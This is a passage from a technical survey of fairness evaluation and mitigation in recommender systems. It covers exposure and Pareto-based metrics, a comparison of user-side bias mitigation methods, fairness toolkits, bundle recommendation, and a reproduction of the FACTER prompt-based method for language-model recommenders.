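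The experiment also shows what an operator can gain by measuring exposure. On Last.fm, the most accurate recommender had an NDCG of 0.223 and a coverage of 0.43, while the fairest had an NDCG of 0.219 and a coverage of 0.68. Neither was trained to be fair, so choosing a different standard model would have been enough to get many more items recommended with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Adding relevance to the formula

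A system can get a perfect score on all the metrics above by showing every item equally often to people who don't want it. Other metrics therefore combine exposure with relevance. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, tested all the metrics of this kind they could find up to October 2023. They used four datasets (Last.fm, Amazon beauty products, short videos and a larger set of MovieLens ratings) and four recommenders. They ran each recommender once unchanged and once with an extra step that moved rarely shown items up the list.

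The combined metrics fell into three clusters:

- Inequity of amortised attention, here applied to single items, mostly followed accuracy. So did two others. Their correlations with ordinary accuracy metrics ranged from 0.57 to 1.
- Metrics based on envy (how much an item would gain by taking another item's places), on differences between pairs of items, or on each item's total exposure tended to side with exposure fairness and against accuracy.
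- Two metrics that count the items doing at least 10% better or worse than under a random ranking followed neither consistently.

Metrics from different clusters often ranked the systems in opposite orders. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics reliably accounts for both fairness and relevance.

Many of the scores were also too small to be useful. On Last.fm, one system had an NDCG of 0.26 and a Jain's index of 0.08, while another had 0.10 and 0.22, yet five of the combined metrics differed by 0.001 or less between the two. These formulas average over the whole catalogue, and most items are neither relevant to a given user nor shown to them, so most terms are close to zero. On the film data, three metrics for which 0 is the fairest score gave the same systems scores of roughly 1, 0.25 and 0 respectively.

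A follow-up study in the thesis rescaled some of these formulas and rated them all on 16 desirable properties, such as working without complete relevance data and running in under a minute on large datasets. A rescaled metric based on differences between pairs of items had 14 of the 16, failing only because it was too slow on large data and its scores could not be computed item by item. But it belongs to the cluster of metrics that favor exposure fairness over accuracy, so it does not balance the two.

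### Distance from the best compromise

The team's alternative keeps accuracy and fairness as separate scores and measures how far a system is from the best compromise possible with the data. A set of recommendations is Pareto-optimal if no other set is better on one score without being worse on the other. The pairs of scores from all Pareto-optimal sets form the Pareto frontier.

*Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) describes how to construct the trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness. Checking every possible set of lists would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from the most accurate lists possible, built from user choices withheld from the recommenders for testing. It then replaces the most frequently shown item in one user's list with an item not yet shown to anyone or, if there is none,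 the one shown least. It repeats this until items appear as evenly as possible, recording accuracy and fairness along the way. The evaluator picks a reference point on the curve with a weight α, where 0 prioritizes relevance, 1 prioritizes fairness and 0.5 marks the midpoint. A system's score is its distance from that point, and lower is better.

In the team's illustration, system A is the fairest, B is the most accurate and C is in between. Averaging the fairness and accuracy scores gives A 0.55, B 0.43 and C 0.50, so A ranks first. Their distances from the midpoint of the frontier are 0.58, 0.58 and 0.38, so C is closest and ranks first on that measure. The average favours A because it gives a point of fairness the same weight as a point of accuracy, even if one is much easier to gain than the other.

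They applied the method to six datasets with four recommenders, using each recommender alone and with each of three ways of reordering its lists for fairness. The most accurate of the 16 resulting systems was not the fairest on any dataset, so choosing a system requires weighing accuracy against fairness. Twelve pairs of metrics were suitable, each combining one of four accuracy metrics with Jain's index, entropy or the Gini index. Coverage was unsuitable because on some data the most accurate lists already included every item, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

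To test robustness, the team compared their frontier with the true one, found by exhaustive search, and tried artificial recommendations, other distance formulas and other values of α. They conclude that their method is more robust than existing ways of combining fairness and relevance. Older metrics, including the simple average, were not reliable substitutes for it, and the gap was wider on larger datasets.

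This is a better basis for comparison than the combined metrics, but because it measures the distance to one point on the frontier, it can rank a system lower for exceeding that point. Suppose the reference point has an accuracy and a fairness of 0.6. A system with an accuracy of 0.6 and a fairness of 0.5 is 0.1 away. A system that is equally fair but has an accuracy of 0.9 is 0.32 away, so it ranks lower despite being more accurate. This cannot happen if all systems score below the reference point on both measures, which evaluators should check before relying on the ranking. Choosing α also requires a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, which robustness tests cannot settle.

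### Similar users and equally good lists

The usual metrics of individual fairness for users measure how much recommendation quality varies from person to person. They count any variation as unfair, even between a person with common tastes and one whose interests match only a few items. One older metric accounts for similarity between users, but it measures only whether similar users receive similar items, not whether the items suit them.

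Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a metric that combines the two ideas, called pairwise user unfairness. Each pair of users *u* and *v* contributes

similarity(*u*, *v*) × |quality(*u*) − quality(*v*)|,

and the metric adds up the contributions and scales the total by the number of pairs. Similarity comes from past behaviour and quality from a score such as NDCG. Suppose the bookkeeper's list has an NDCG of 0.62 and another jobseeker's has 0.22. If their histories have a similarity of 0.8, the pair contributes 0.32. If the similarity is 0.1, it contributes only 0.04.

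The team compared this metric with the older ones on four datasets and seven recommenders, and then on artificial lists. In one test, every user started with a list containing as many relevant items as possible, and the researchers switched 10% of the users at a time to lists with nothing relevant. Unfairness should peak when half the users have good lists and half have bad ones, and disappear when all the lists are equally bad. Only the new metric and the standard deviation of quality followed this pattern. The Gini index kept rising as the lists got worse, so it did not separate poor quality from unequal quality. When the researchers changed how similar the users were, the new metric changed but the standard deviation did not, as its formula implies.

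On real data, however, the new metric's scores can fall within a very narrow range, a defect the team criticises in other metrics. On the video dataset, all the scores were between 0 and 0.0003, because few users there have much in common. Inaccurate systems also tend to get better scores. On the same dataset, the best score on one version of the metric went to the least accurate of the seven recommenders, which found a relevant item for only 4% of users. Nearly all users received equally useless lists, which counts as fair under the metric's definition. The metric therefore needs to be used alongside an accuracy score, and it is better suited to comparing systems on one dataset than to judging a single system.

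Its definition of similarity also depends on the history a site has recorded. If women trained as bookkeepers have mostly clicked on clerical posts, they will look dissimilar to men with the same training who clicked on management posts, so differences in recommendation quality between the two groups will count for less.

### When groups look equal and individuals do not

Another study in the thesis used the same formulas for groups and individuals to compare the two kinds of fairness directly. It covered eight recommenders and three datasets. In one hand-picked example, a group of 11 users had an average NDCG of 0.546 and a group of 901 had 0.471. The Gini index was 0.037 between the groups, which is close to perfect equality, but 0.446 across all 912 individuals.

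Rampisela and co-authors found that group scores tended to hide unfairness between individuals, however they divided the users. No group metric consistently ranked the systems in the same order as an individual metric. Fairness between groups also got worse when they defined the groups by more attributes at once. Comparing only the averages for women and men will miss both effects.

Group and individual scores differ partly because averaging removes the variation within a group. Part of the gap may also be noise. When a test hides only a few choices per user, one lucky or unlucky recommendation can change that person's NDCG a great deal. An individual Gini index of 0.446 may therefore overstate how unequally the system treats people. It still shows that quality varied widely among people whose group averages were close, which the group score didn't capture.

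### Choosing a metric

Rampisela's team considers the original formulas good enough for finding which of several systems spreads exposure most evenly, because rescaling doesn't change how the systems rank. For judging how fair a single system is, the team recommends the rescaled versions of Jain's index, coverage, entropy, the Gini index and the fraction of satisfied items, but rules out the last of these when there are fewer slots than items. It advises against reading one metric's score on another's scale, even after rescaling, and against using the two metrics based on random exposure.

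When relevance also matters, Rampisela and colleagues advised measuring it separately from fairness. They later proposed using the distance to the Pareto frontier as a measure when a single ranking is needed. For users, Rampisela advises measuring fairness between individuals as well as between groups.

An operator can learn from this advice which formulas work, but much less about which kind of fairness people want. Rampisela points out that few studies have asked users and others affected by recommendations what they consider fair, and that the participants come from a limited range of backgrounds. Some of the ideas participants favoured were closer to privacy, inclusion and transparency than to equal exposure or equal accuracy. Few existing fairness metrics cover any of these ideas, and Rampisela suggests that researchers use such studies to design new metrics.

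## Eight of fifteen methods for reducing bias against users, tested under one protocol

Dozens of published methods aim to reduce bias against groups of users, such as when a recommender serves women worse than men, but their inventors rarely tested them against one another. In 2022 Ludovico Boratto, Gianni Fenu, Mirko Marras and Giacomo Medda of the University of Cagliari published what they describe as the first attempt to compare a wide range of user-side methods under one protocol. Their comparison serves here as a baseline, since later ones cover newer recommenders and item-side fairness. Medda's doctoral thesis, *Unfairness Assessment, Explanation and Mitigation in Machine Learning Models for Personalization* (2024), gives the results in detail and extends them.

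The team searched the proceedings of nine major conferences and the journals of four publishers and found 15 papers that proposed a suitable method. They looked for each method's code in the paper and then on the web, and finally emailed the authors. Eight of the 15 methods were reproducible, meaning that their code ran and needed only small changes to accept new data.

The eight methods pursue two goals, equity and independence. Equity means that a recommender works equally well for each group, while independence means that its predictions do not depend on a user's group. Vassøy and Langseth draw a similar distinction between comparing the quality of recommendations and comparing the recommendations themselves.

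### Three ways to intervene

The simplest of the eight methods changes the training data. In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018), Michael Ekstrand and colleagues examined whether users of different ages and genders get equally useful recommendations. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson repeated the work in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, and report that Ekstrand's team found significant differences between women and men on two datasets and between age groups on one.

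Ekstrand's method resamples the training data until the groups are balanced. The film dataset MovieLens 1M, for example, has about 4,331 men and 1,709 women. One way to balance it is to keep all the women, draw 1,709 men at random and train the model on those 3,418 people. Errors on women's ratings then weigh about as much in training as errors on men's. But the model learns nothing from the other 2,622 men. Resampling also cannot remove a gap between the groups that is caused by something other than their sizes, such as one group having more varied tastes.

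Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) instead change the training goal of a model that predicts star ratings, aiming for predictions that reveal nothing about a user's gender. As in other fairness-aware training, they add a weighted penalty to the prediction error. The penalty, *D*, is the difference between the two groups' predicted ratings.

The simplest choice for *D* compares only the groups' averages. Suppose a model predicts 3.6 stars on average for both women and men, but the standard deviation is 0.3 for women and 0.6 for men. The averages match, yet a prediction of 5 stars almost certainly belongs to a man. Kamishima and colleagues therefore developed terms that also compare variances. One uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two bell curves with means *m*₁ and *m*₂ and variances *v*₁ and *v*₂ is

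*D* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / [4(*v*₁ + *v*₂)] + ½ ln[(*v*₁ + *v*₂) / (2√(*v*₁*v*₂))].

In the example the first part is 0 and the second is 0.11, so training would push the two spreads together.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, leave the data and model alone and rebuild the finished lists. The method has four steps:

1. An ordinary recommender scores the items and gives each user a long list of candidates.
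2. The operator chooses ε, the largest acceptable difference in average recommendation quality between two groups of users.
3. A solver picks a fixed number of items for every user, such as ten, so that the total predicted score is as high as possible while the difference stays below ε.
4. The system sorts each user's chosen items by their original scores.

The solver handles all users at once. Wang and colleagues call this global re-ranking and point out that one user's list can affect another's. The constraint also depends on knowing which items suit each user, which a live shop would have to estimate from earlier behaviour when it builds a list.

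Li and colleagues designed the method for active and inactive shoppers on Amazon, though Deldjoo and colleagues doubted that differences between these groups count as unfairness. With a neural recommender on grocery data, the method cut the difference in NDCG between the groups from 0.32 to 0.11. But NDCG for active shoppers fell from 0.683 to 0.500, while for inactive shoppers it rose only from 0.361 to 0.392, so about 86% of the reduction came from worse recommendations for active shoppers. The average over all shoppers still rose slightly, from 0.389 to 0.401, because the inactive group is much larger.

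The other five methods are variations on these approaches. Burke and colleagues balance the groups among the "neighbours" whose behaviour shapes a user's recommendations. Frisch and colleagues sort users into clusters meant to be independent of gender or age. Wu and colleagues train a model to remove this information from its representation of each user. Rastegarpanah and colleagues add invented users, and Ashokan and Haas adjust the predicted ratings after training.

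### One protocol for all eight

The Cagliari team needed public data that recorded gender or age and contained at least 200,000 ratings. They used two datasets:

| | MovieLens 1M | LastFM 1K |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,040 | 268 |
| Items | 3,952 films | 51,609 artists |
| Ratings | 1,000,209 | 200,586, derived from play counts |
| Gender | 71.7% men, 28.3% women | 57.8% men, 42.2% women |
| Age | 56.6% under 35 | 57.8% under 25 |

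Both datasets are old. The MovieLens users joined the site in 2000, and the LastFM listening records end in 2009. The LastFM sample is small because the team kept only listeners who had reported their gender and age and played at least 20 artists.

The team split age into two groups because many of the methods can handle only two. On MovieLens this meant merging seven age bands into under and over 35, so a method could equalise the two groups' averages while serving teenagers or pensioners badly. The data recorded gender only as male or female.

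For each user, the team kept a fifth of the ratings for testing, using the most recent ones where dates were available. They tested each method on the recommenders its inventors had used, running each recommender once with the method and once without. Three of the methods produce ranked lists, four predict ratings, and Ekstrand's does both. The team scored ranked lists with NDCG and predicted ratings with root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical size of a mistake in stars.

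They measured equity with the utility gap, here the majority group's score minus the minority group's. For independence they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares the two groups' predicted scores:

distance = the largest value of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|,

where *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of each group's predictions that are no higher than *x*. If 40% of the predictions for women and 45% of those for men are at most 3.5 stars, and no other rating gives a larger difference, the distance is 0.05. Medda gives this formula but also describes the distance as the area between the two curves, which is a different quantity. In either version, 0 means that the two groups' predictions have the same distribution.

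The team calls the utility gap "demographic parity", a term often used for the exposure ratio in research on rankings. In research on classification, the term is a synonym for independence, as Li and colleagues explain, so a reader who knows it from there would expect it to describe the study's other metric, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

### Small effects, and not always in the expected direction

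Most methods barely changed recommendation quality. On MovieLens, NDCG started between 0.110 and 0.140 for the better models and usually moved by no more than 0.006. Burke's method was an exception. When applied to age groups, it lowered NDCG from 0.084 to 0.048 on MovieLens and from 0.320 to 0.207 on LastFM.

The second was that few methods reduced unfairness much. Ekstrand's resampling narrowed the gap between men and women on MovieLens from 0.038 to 0.030 with one recommender and from 0.031 to 0.024 with another. Burke's method made the system less fair by both metrics, widening the gap from 0.022 to 0.028 and raising the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from 0.032 to 0.115.

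Two methods for predicting ratings seem to contradict this, but they probably just improved poorly fitted models, which helped everyone and happened to help the worse-served group most. On LastFM, Rastegarpanah's method cut the gap between men and women from 0.145 to 0.029 stars, and Wu's cut it from 0.151 to 0.038. They started from the two least accurate models in the test, with errors of 1.49 and 1.61 stars, and brought these down to 1.19 and 1.28, close to the errors of the other models. On MovieLens, where the same two models started out much more accurate, neither method changed the gap by more than 0.004 stars.

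The third finding was that the minority group did not always get worse recommendations. Men received better lists than women on MovieLens, but women received better lists on LastFM, where the gap with one recommender was 0.127 in their favour. When users were grouped by age on MovieLens, those under 35 got better ranked lists, while those 35 and over got more accurate predicted ratings. An operator who assumed that the smaller group needed help could therefore widen an existing gap.

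The evidence is stronger for gender than for age. On LastFM, seven of the nine untreated list-making models had a statistically significant gap between women and men, but only three had one between age groups. With only 268 listeners, a few unusual ones can noticeably shift a group's average. The significance tests check whether two groups differ, but not whether a method changed the gap.

### Fairer by one metric, less fair by the other

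Kamishima's method shows how equity and independence can conflict. These are the results for the version that uses the Bhattacharyya distance:

| Data and grouping | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Size of the utility gap, in stars | Group with larger errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 0.056 → 0.032 | 0.029 → 0.046 | Women |
| MovieLens, age | 0.084 → 0.018 | 0.039 → 0.031 | Under 35 |
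| LastFM, gender | 0.067 → 0.029 | 0.014 → 0.029 | Men |
| LastFM, age | 0.124 → 0.047 | 0.045 → 0.065 | Under 25 |

On MovieLens, the predictions for women and men became more alike, as Kamishima and colleagues intended. But the predictions for women were already less accurate, and the difference in accuracy grew by more than half. The average error over all users rose only from 0.863 to 0.870 stars, so someone who checked only overall accuracy and independence would have considered the method a success.

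A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose women supply 28% of the ratings and rate films 0.10 stars higher than men on average. If the model has to predict the same average for both groups, the total squared error is smallest when that average is 28% of the way from the men's true average to the women's. The average prediction is then 0.028 stars too high for men and 0.072 too low for women. The error is larger for women because they supply fewer ratings, so their errors count for less in the total.

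This explanation fits both MovieLens results. When users were grouped by age, the smaller group initially had more accurate predictions, so adding error to that group narrowed the gap, and the method improved both metrics. The explanation doesn't fit LastFM, where the gap grew to the larger group's disadvantage. This mismatch may be due to the small sample or to differences between the groups that averages don't capture.

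The version that compares only averages did worse on MovieLens when the groups were women and men. It left the distance at 0.056 and still widened the utility gap to 0.048. One possible reason is that groups with the same average can still differ in variance, which is why Kamishima and colleagues included variance.

Whether it is worth giving up equity to gain independence depends on how the recommender is used. If women and men like different films, making their predicted ratings alike reduces accuracy for little benefit. On a job site, predictions that differ by gender may steer women towards lower-paid work, so some loss of accuracy could be justified.

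### Why the team could not rank the methods

The team tested the methods under one protocol but on different recommender models. It kept each method on its inventors' models because moving it to another would often have required arbitrary design choices and changes to the core of the method. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a method from that of the underlying model.

Ekstrand's resampling reduced the gap between men and women on MovieLens by 21% with ItemKNN, a model that recommends items similar to those a user already likes. Li's re-ranking reduced it by 24% with BiasedMF, a form of matrix factorisation. These reductions are similar, but ItemKNN's gap was still 0.030 after resampling, while BiasedMF's was only 0.017 before any treatment. An operator using ItemKNN would have narrowed the gap more by switching to BiasedMF than by resampling, though ranking quality, measured by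 NDCG, would have fallen from 0.140 to 0.112.

The team later tested the two most portable methods on other models. Resampling now widened the gap on BiasedMF from 0.017 to 0.027. Li's re-ranking nearly closed the gap on a model that relies on similar users, but reduced the model's NDCG from 0.137 to 0.043. A ranking of the methods based on one model would therefore have been misleading for another.

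A method's setup affected its results even on the same model. In the 2022 results, Li's re-ranking left BiasedMF's NDCG at 0.112 and reduced the gap from 0.017 to 0.013. In the later run, the gap fell to 0.001 but NDCG fell to 0.051, so the finding that mitigation barely affects quality does not hold for this version. This is probably because the solver could now choose from all the predictions instead of only the top of each list, which gave it more ways to equalise the groups, including replacing good items with poor ones.

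In the later run, Li's method also had an excellent Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.006, down from 0.035, but Medda explains in a footnote that this is an artefact. The method keeps ten items per user and sets the scores of all the others to zero, so almost all the scores are identical for women and men, whichever ten films it recommends.

*Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, a 2022 position paper, raises a more basic objection to looking for a single best method. It argues that user-side fairness should depend on the particular problem, and gives the example of autistic users, who may need recommendations that take account of sensory aversions. None of the eight methods would help with that, even if it equalised NDCG between women and men.

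### Eight properties for judging a method

In *Practical perspectives of consumer fairness in recommendation*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2023) assessed methods on eight properties instead of one overall score. They covered the eight methods for ranked lists among the original 15. They could only partly assess four of these, whose code they had been unable to run in 2022.

| Property | Meaning | What the team found |
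|---|---|---|
| Applicability | The method runs on many kinds of model without major changes | Greatest for methods that change the training data |
| Coherence | It reduces a gap without reversing it | On LastFM, Burke's method turned a gap of 0.060 in women's favour into one of 0.072 in men's |
| Consistency | It reduces unfairness on every dataset and for every grouping | Only Li's method did, and only by the team's own metrics |
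| Data robustness | It copes with uneven data, such as a few very popular items | Resampling did for gender on MovieLens, but not for age on LastFM |
| Reproducibility | Other researchers can run the code | Code for six of the eight was eventually public |
| Scalability | Time and memory remain manageable as the data grow | On MovieLens, resampling took 0.01 seconds and Burke's method about ten hours; Li's needed about 20 GB of memory |
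| Trade-off management | It preserves recommendation quality | Resampling was best |
| Transferability | It works on models other than those its inventors used | Neither of the two methods tested did so reliably |

Whether a method reduced the gap consistently depended heavily on the metric. Li and colleagues had measured quality with F1, which counts how many suitable items appear in a list but ignores their order. When the Cagliari team used F1 instead of NDCG, Li's method no longer reduced the gap in every setting. On LastFM, for example, the gap between age groups grew from 0.002 to 0.009 with BiasedMF. No method reduced the gap consistently when measured with the metrics from its original paper.

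Ekstrand's and Li's methods have the most above-average ratings in the summary table of *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation*, by Boratto, Fenu, Medda and colleagues, with seven and six respectively. The ratings are relative, so a method can do well just because the others did worse. Li's method is rated above average for preserving quality even though it roughly halved NDCG on several models, and for transferability even though the paper's text concludes that it isn't transferable. An operator should check the underlying numbers for the properties that matter most instead of counting favourable ratings.

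Reproducibility is the easiest of the eight for a method's inventors to improve. In *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) reran their own more recent method for user-side fairness and documented its code, data and settings. The documentation makes it easier for others to check the method, but the rerun was not an independent check.

The team recommends checking the eight properties before testing a method in user studies or live experiments, but it ran neither. Users would probably notice if half the good recommendations disappeared from their lists. It is much less clear whether women on a film site would notice a gap of 0.030 instead of 0.038, and researchers cannot find that out from stored ratings.

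## Replications and shared toolkits for item-side and language-model recommenders

The Cagliari team could not rank the user-side methods it tested in 2022, partly because each ran on its inventors' own recommender models. Inventors still run most comparisons themselves. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, for example, reports that its new method consistently beats strong competitors on three datasets. A formal comparison would have to meet at least four requirements:

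- Common data splits: researchers train every method on the same part of the data and test it on the same hidden part.
- Equal tuning: they search equally hard for good settings for every method, such as the weight λ that training gives to fairness.
- Several metrics: they check whether a method that does well on one fairness metric also does well on others.
- Reported uncertainty: they repeat each run, because training involves chance, and report how much the scores vary.

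Published papers often lack the details needed to check their experiments. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, examined 50 papers from the reproducibility track of RecSys, a leading recommender-systems conference, and found that 29 did not report how the data had been split. Nineteen of the 50 present datasets, tools or surveys and may not have needed a split, but at least ten experimental papers still omitted this information. Some papers list their models' settings, while others rely on a framework's defaults or give no details. Code sharing has become more common since 2022, especially in papers that introduce data or tools. Fairness metrics appear only sporadically. Because the sample comes from a track devoted to reproducibility, reporting elsewhere is probably no better.

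### FairDiverse, a toolkit with 28 methods

*FairDiverse* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that runs 28 methods for fairness or diversity in one framework. Nineteen are for recommendation and the rest for search. Of the nineteen, ten intervene when the model is trained or prompted, and nine reorder the finished list. The toolkit includes four conventional recommenders and three language models, and supports 43 public datasets.

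The published comparison of recommendation methods is much smaller. It uses one dataset, from the video game shop Steam, and measures how evenly the lists cover the different categories of game. All methods run on their default settings, and the results are single scores with no measure of uncertainty. These are some of the results for ten-item lists, where MMF (max-min fairness) reflects how the worst-off categories fare:

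| Method | NDCG (higher is better) | MMF (higher is fairer) | Gini index (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairDual, which gives more weight to training examples from worst-off groups | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.712 |
| FairNeg, which changes the unchosen items that the model learns to rank lower | 0.296 | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| Minmax-SGD, which changes how often training draws on each group | 0.267 | 0.022 | 0.750 |
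| Llama 3, a language model, with fairness instructions | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.733 |

FairDual was the most accurate method and FairNeg the fairest. With 20-item lists, Llama 3 overtook FairNeg on MMF, but FairNeg kept the best Gini index. Xu and colleagues write that the language models were generally fairer than the other methods. This is true for MMF on the longer lists, but on ten-item lists each of the three had a worse Gini index than at least seven of the eight conventional methods.

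The reordering methods differed more. One called RAIF scored 0.988 on a version of NDCG that compares the new list with the original, and had a Gini index of 0.33. Four of its eight competitors (FairSync, FairRec, FairRec+ and TaxRank) did worse on both scores. It would be premature to discard them, because each method can trade accuracy for fairness to varying degrees, and these results cover only the default settings. FairRec also has a different aim, which is to guarantee each item a minimum of exposure, and a metric of evenness between categories does not measure that.

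Xu and colleagues also observe that reordering produced fairer lists than changes to training. The Gini indices were 0.14 to 0.53 for reordering and 0.67 to 0.75 for the other methods. But the two groups of methods ran on different recommenders, and the published tables include no untreated recommender for either. The tables therefore don't show how much of the difference is due to the methods, or whether a particular method reduced unfairness.

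Xu and colleagues say they aimed to show how to analyse such results, not to rank the methods. Their demonstration meets the requirements for common data and several metrics, but not those for tuning and uncertainty. The toolkit should make all four requirements much easier to meet, although it cannot yet test methods over repeated retraining.

### Bundles, where two parity metrics disagree

Some recommenders suggest bundles, such as playlists or outfits, instead of single items. Sellers or musicians then receive attention only through the bundles that contain their items. Nguyen, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation*, reran four bundle recommenders on book lists from Youshu, playlists from NetEase and outfits from iFashion. They tested no mitigation methods, so the study shows how item-side fairness varies between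 ordinary systems, but not how to improve it.

The team split each dataset at random, with 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. It took the models' settings from the original papers. It used six metrics to compare popular bundles with other bundles, and popular items with other items. The team divided each bundle's exposure equally among its items, so a bundle with an exposure of 0.9 and ten items gives each item 0.09. Equal exposure is a strong assumption for NetEase, where the average playlist has 78 tracks and few listeners will reach them all.

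No recommender was best in every setting. On the Youshu data, CrossCBR was the fairest recommender by all six metrics at the level of book lists, while BunCa was the most accurate. At the level of single books, the fairest system depended on the metric. Two metrics that are both meant to measure equal exposure gave opposite results for CrossCBR and a third system, MultiCBR.

The published scores make it possible to work out why. They imply that the popular group consists of about 41 of the 4,771 book lists and about 240 of the 32,770 books:

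| | MultiCBR | CrossCBR |
|---|---|---|
| Popular lists' share of exposure | 78% | 67% |
| Popular books' share of exposure | 32% | 29% |
| Exposure of an average popular book, relative to an average other book | 64 times | 56 times |

Expected exposure disparity depends on each group's total exposure. MultiCBR is fairer for books by this metric because 32% is closer to half than 29% is, but equal totals would mean giving half of all exposure to less than 1% of the books. The exposure ratio, as Nguyen and colleagues define it, compares average exposure per book, and CrossCBR is fairer by that metric. The two metrics agree about book lists because popular lists receive more than half of the exposure with either system, so reducing their share improves both scores.

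Expected exposure disparity, which Raj and Ekstrand recommended, can therefore be misleading when one group is much smaller than the other, as the group of popular items usually is.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that exposure was generally fairer in the recommendations for users who choose bundles more often than single items. These users are a small minority (498 of 18,528 on NetEase). The study meets the requirements for common splits and several metrics, but it takes its settings from papers that aimed for accuracy and reports no uncertainty. On one metric, the four systems' scores for books on Youshu ranged only from 0.048 to 0.049, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

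### FACTER, a method for language models

A language model can act as a recommender if it receives a user's history as text and a request for, say, ten film titles. It may also receive the user's gender, age and occupation, and let these influence its choices. Many operators use such models through an outside company's service and cannot retrain them. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram designed FACTER (2025) for this situation. It monitors the recommendations and rewrites the prompt:

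1. On a set of past users, FACTER finds pairs with similar histories but different gender, age or occupation.
2. It gives each recommendation a score *S* = *d* + 0.7Δ. Here *d* is how far the recommended film is from one the user went on to choose, and Δ is the largest distance from the films recommended to similar users in other groups. Another model measures these distances by comparing texts.
3. It sets a threshold *Q* that 90% of the scores do not exceed.
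4. When a new recommendation scores above *Q*, FACTER records a violation. If the same pattern recurs at least three times among recent violations, such as romance films for women, it adds an instruction to the prompt to avoid it.
5. It also moves the threshold to 0.95*Q* + 0.05*S*.

The original paper reported far fewer violations with almost no loss of accuracy. Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, rebuilt the method and tested it on MovieLens and on Amazon film and television reviews. They used three language models and ran every experiment three times. These are the results for MovieLens with Llama 3, before and after applying FACTER:

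| | Original paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.458 → 0.445 | 0.035 → 0.029 |
| Violations | 112 → 5 | 42.7 → 9.0 with the moving threshold, or 35.3 with the initial one |
| Largest difference between groups' average recommendations (SNSR) | 0.083 → 0.041 | 0.037 → 0.032 |
| Change in recommendations when the user's attributes change (CFR) | 0.742 → 0.591 | 0.667 → 0.702 |

The fall in violations came mostly from the moving threshold. FACTER updates its threshold only when a score exceeds it, so the threshold can only rise. If the threshold *Q* is 1.00 and a recommendation scores 1.60, the new threshold is 1.03, and a later score of 1.02 no longer counts as a violation. On the Amazon data, violations fell from 107.7 to 3.0 when counted against the moving threshold but rose to 110.7 when counted against the initial one. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues report standard deviations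 of about 6 for MovieLens, so the fall from 42.7 to 35.3 is not clearly distinguishable from chance.

They also argue that the new instructions failed to make recommendations fairer, because the average Δ among violations rose from 0.87 to 1.28 over three passes through the data. This is weak evidence, because as the threshold rises, only the most extreme cases still count as violations, so their average would rise even if the recommendations stayed the same. The published figures imply that the average Δ across all recommendations was about 0.02 in both the first and third passes, so the instructions appear to have made little difference.

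The very low accuracy is a separate problem. The model had to produce titles from memory, and more than a quarter of those it generated for MovieLens did not match any film in the catalogue. The team therefore ran another test in which the model ranked 40 films, including the ten that the user reviewed next. NDCG was 0.466 with an ordinary prompt, 0.456 with a fixed instruction to be fair and 0.438 with FACTER. The numbers of violations by the initial threshold were 61.3, 55.7 and 60.3 respectively. An instruction of a sentence or two thus did about as well as the whole monitoring system. On Amazon, the fixed instruction had slightly better accuracy than FACTER but slightly more violations.

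### What the original paper left open

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues do not conclude that the original results were wrong. The paper and its released code left out or contradicted several choices that affect the scores:

| Choice | Original paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Which recommendations count as correct | Implies one correct film per user, but the scores require several | The next ten films the user reviewed |
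| How to match generated titles to the catalogue | Not mentioned | A text similarity of at least 0.65, as in the code |
| How the threshold changes | The text suggests a fall, but one equation keeps it fixed | The update in step 5, as in the code |
| How to calculate SNSR | From the model's internal weights | From the average recommendations for each group, as in the code |
| Smallest group to include in SNSR | Not mentioned | 30 cases, as in the code |

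The first choice matters most for accuracy. If only one film is correct, NDCG cannot be higher than recall, because recall is 1 whenever that film appears in the list, while NDCG is 1 only if the film is at the top. The original paper reports an NDCG of 0.445 and a recall of 0.389, so several films must have counted as correct. A broader definition of a correct film than the reproduction's would give higher scores.

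The minimum group size also removes most of the evidence about group fairness. Combining gender, age and occupation gives 294 possible groups, but only two had 30 cases in the MovieLens test data, and none did in the Amazon data. The Amazon reviews don't record these attributes, so both teams assigned them artificially. Results on that dataset therefore show how the model reacts to a label in the prompt, not how it treats real women and men.

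The reproduction meets the requirements for common data, several metrics and reported uncertainty. It used FACTER's original settings without further tuning. It couldn't include UP5, the main competitor in the original paper, because the public code was incomplete and a trained model was missing. The UP5 authors did not reply to a request for the code. The study therefore compares one mitigation method with only two simpler prompts, which is enough to question FACTER's benefit but not to rank it among other methods.

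### Four ways to test a language model

Better reporting would not be enough to make results for language models comparable, because researchers also test different things. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, sort the existing tests into four families:

| Family | What researchers check | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attributes | Whether the list changes when the prompt gives a different gender or age | Overlap between lists, SNSR |
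| Preference alignment | Whether the change makes the recommendations less useful | Difference in benefit between groups |
| Specific uses | Whether groups get comparable outcomes in, for example, job recommendation | Statistical parity, equal opportunity |
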